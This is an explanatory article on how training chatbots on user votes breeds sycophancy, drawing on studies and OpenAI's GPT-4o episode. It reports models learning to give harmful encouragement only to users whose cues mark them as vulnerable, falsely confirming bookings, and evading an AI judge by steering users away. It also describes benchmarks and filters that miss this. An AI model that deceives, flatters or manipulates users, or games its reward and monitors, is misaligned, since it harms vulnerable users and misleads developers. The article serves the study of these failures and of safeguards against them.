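Averaging reward over all users doesn't stop a model from learning to give vulnerable users harmful encouragement, because the model can respond differently in each situation. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are vulnerable and approve of harmful encouragement, while the rest disapprove. If everyone votes, giving it to all of them gets 200 votes up and 9,800 down, so training discourages it. But suppose some cue appears in the descriptions of 180 vulnerable users and 98 others. Giving harmful encouragement only where the cue appears gets 180 votes up and 98 down,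 so training favours it there. If the cue appeared for 490 of the other users instead of 98, training would discourage it there too. The more information a model has about its users, the more accurately such cues can identify vulnerable ones. That may be relevant to OpenAI's remark that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

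### Safety data and AI judges

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

The second safeguard used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. This is harder for a judge to recognise than a false confirmation, because changing the subject with a question about the weather looks like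 ordinary conversation. Even where the judge recognised most of the harm, the model could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

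The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation, and it quite often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for their supposed benefit. The model had not been trained on written reasoning, so training on votes had changed the reasoning indirectly. Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

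### Were the users realistic?

The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, so one could object that they decided in advance what would win approval. They concede that the feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. But they argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, because the model can find that minority. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

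Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude, and a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. These rates are well below 2 per cent. They would still amount to a lot of people across hundreds of millions of users, but the evidence that models learn to target groups that small is weaker.

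Simulated users can also react differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users became highly sycophantic towards the model after its first reply and then escalated, while real users became only slightly more so. In simulated conversations the user was more sycophantic than the model, whereas in real ones it was the other way round. A simulated user who agrees so readily is probably easier to please than a person, so experiments like the booking test may exaggerate how quickly manipulation pays. (The simulated users in *PRISM-X* were not the same ones, and those in the booking test did at least give negative feedback when they heard about an error.)

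Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their own training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show more harm than training on short ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on a recent frontier model, but later studies have tested parts of the argument. Nie and colleagues at Meta decided against training directly on predicted votes, partly because those votes favoured flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Developers therefore can't assume that their other rewards will cancel out the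 effect of the votes.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After learning only to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high for sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which raised the OLMo 3 model's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

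So a developer who stopped using votes would not get rid of sycophancy. But the study doesn't show that votes are harmless, because these models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, without repeated rounds of live votes. It may even help explain why votes can be dangerous. A model that already agrees with users most of the time gives them many agreeable answers to reward, so training can reinforce flattery without first having to find it by chance.

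### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

The argument also depends on users voting for flattering responses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. When the models were given online forum posts in which other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, they sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

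They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The table shows the effect of the supportive version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
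|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. Their judgement of the conflict did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or neutral, or with whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

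However, the experiments had no neutral condition. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the live chat used one chatbot told to treat the user's actions as justified and another told to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show that people prefer support to disapproval, but people might like a balanced answer just as much as a supportive one.

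In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making people feel valued (by 0.73), but no higher for practical information. A thumbs-up would combine all of these qualities into a single binary rating.

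Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggest that beyond some point, more flattery may not win more approval. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default version 59.6 per cent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. The default was already fairly agreeable, so users may punish disagreement more than they reward additional praise. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could also have missed small differences.

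For politics, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Its title gives the main result.

None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings, and most of the differences in approval are small. But small differences can still affect training. If flattering answers got a thumbs-up from 55 per cent of voters and plain ones from 50 per cent, about 1,600 votes on each kind would usually be enough to detect the gap. A chatbot with many users could collect that many very quickly.

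### Voting after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the verdict later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the answer itself can inflate this expectation. If U is the real benefit to the user, the two kinds of verdict are roughly

immediate: average of U over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

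delayed: average of U over the outcomes a simulator predicts

The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the model can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by describing the product dishonestly. Simulation also avoids waiting for real consequences or letting people suffer them.

The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needed a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the assistant could see which products had it. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. When they trained a model on immediate ratings from a simulated customer, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. The model had learned to say that products had features they lacked.

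Two hundred people then shopped with one of two trained assistants. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on delayed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

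The first ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test using only those ratings would have given no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

Delayed verdicts work well against failures that soon become obvious, such as a missing feature or a booking that doesn't exist, but less well when the user never discovers the failure. People who decided not to buy got no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have received a lower second rating. The booking model learned similar behavior when a judge blocked its false statements. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still held them later in the conversation, and those users would presumably have voted yes a second time.

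The model can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, even though it can't influence them. If the simulator wrongly predicts that customers will be happy with a certain brand, training will favour recommending that brand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold over many stages, as they do with most advice about careers or relationships.

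### Longer-term outcomes

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should catch answers whose appeal wears off and advice that people come to regret. Whether it catches sycophancy depends on how satisfaction is measured, because sycophantic answers can increase both satisfaction and loyalty.

Ibrahim and colleagues' longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. People assigned a sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful than others found a neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. A developer who tracked satisfaction or return visits would have counted these results as a success.

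People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, a harm that chatbot logs don't record. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people. The measure was exploratory and the effect is small, but it went in the opposite direction to users' ratings of the chatbot.

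A developer could run such a study before a major release. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 390 people per version. But three weeks of surveys can't provide a reward for every answer, so the study is better for checking a trained model than for training one.

### Tests that can stop a release

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality. Such a sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, because the change was broad enough for OpenAI to notice within days.

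Narrow changes are much harder to find. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers already count as sycophantic, and a new version becomes sycophantic in every conversation with a vulnerable 2 per cent of users. The overall rate rises only to 70.6 per cent, and detecting that takes about 90,000 test conversations per version. If the developer tested only conversations with vulnerable users, the rate would rise from 70 to 100 per cent, and a few dozen conversations would be enough to detect the change. But the developer would have to know which users to imitate. Williams and colleagues recommend checking the model's answers to the kinds of prompts used in its training, since those contain the cues it may have learned to use. Outsiders can't easily do this, because only the developer has the prompts.

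The pass mark matters too, because a rule that each version must be no more sycophantic than the last would accept a model that started out very sycophantic, as the models in Yang and colleagues' study did. A sycophancy test also won't detect a false booking confirmation, because the confirmation doesn't flatter the user. Detecting one requires a separate test in which the assistant's tools fail and a program compares the assistant's report with what happened.

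### Testers who can overrule the numbers

OpenAI also committed to blocking releases based on expert testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. In April 2025, only these testers had noticed anything wrong during the review. People can notice a change that nobody thought to measure, without needing thousands of votes.

But the testers sensed a problem without identifying it, and letting vague unease block releases will sometimes block a good one. Testers can also miss harm that affects only other users. A confident professional testing a model like the one in the therapy experiment would probably get sensible advice, because the model behaves badly only with users who seem dependent on it. OpenAI's plan for an optional early-testing phase would add more testers, but people who volunteer to give feedback may not resemble the users most at risk.

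Expert review is also slow compared with live training. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so its staff could check a sample of versions by hand but would struggle to approve every one.
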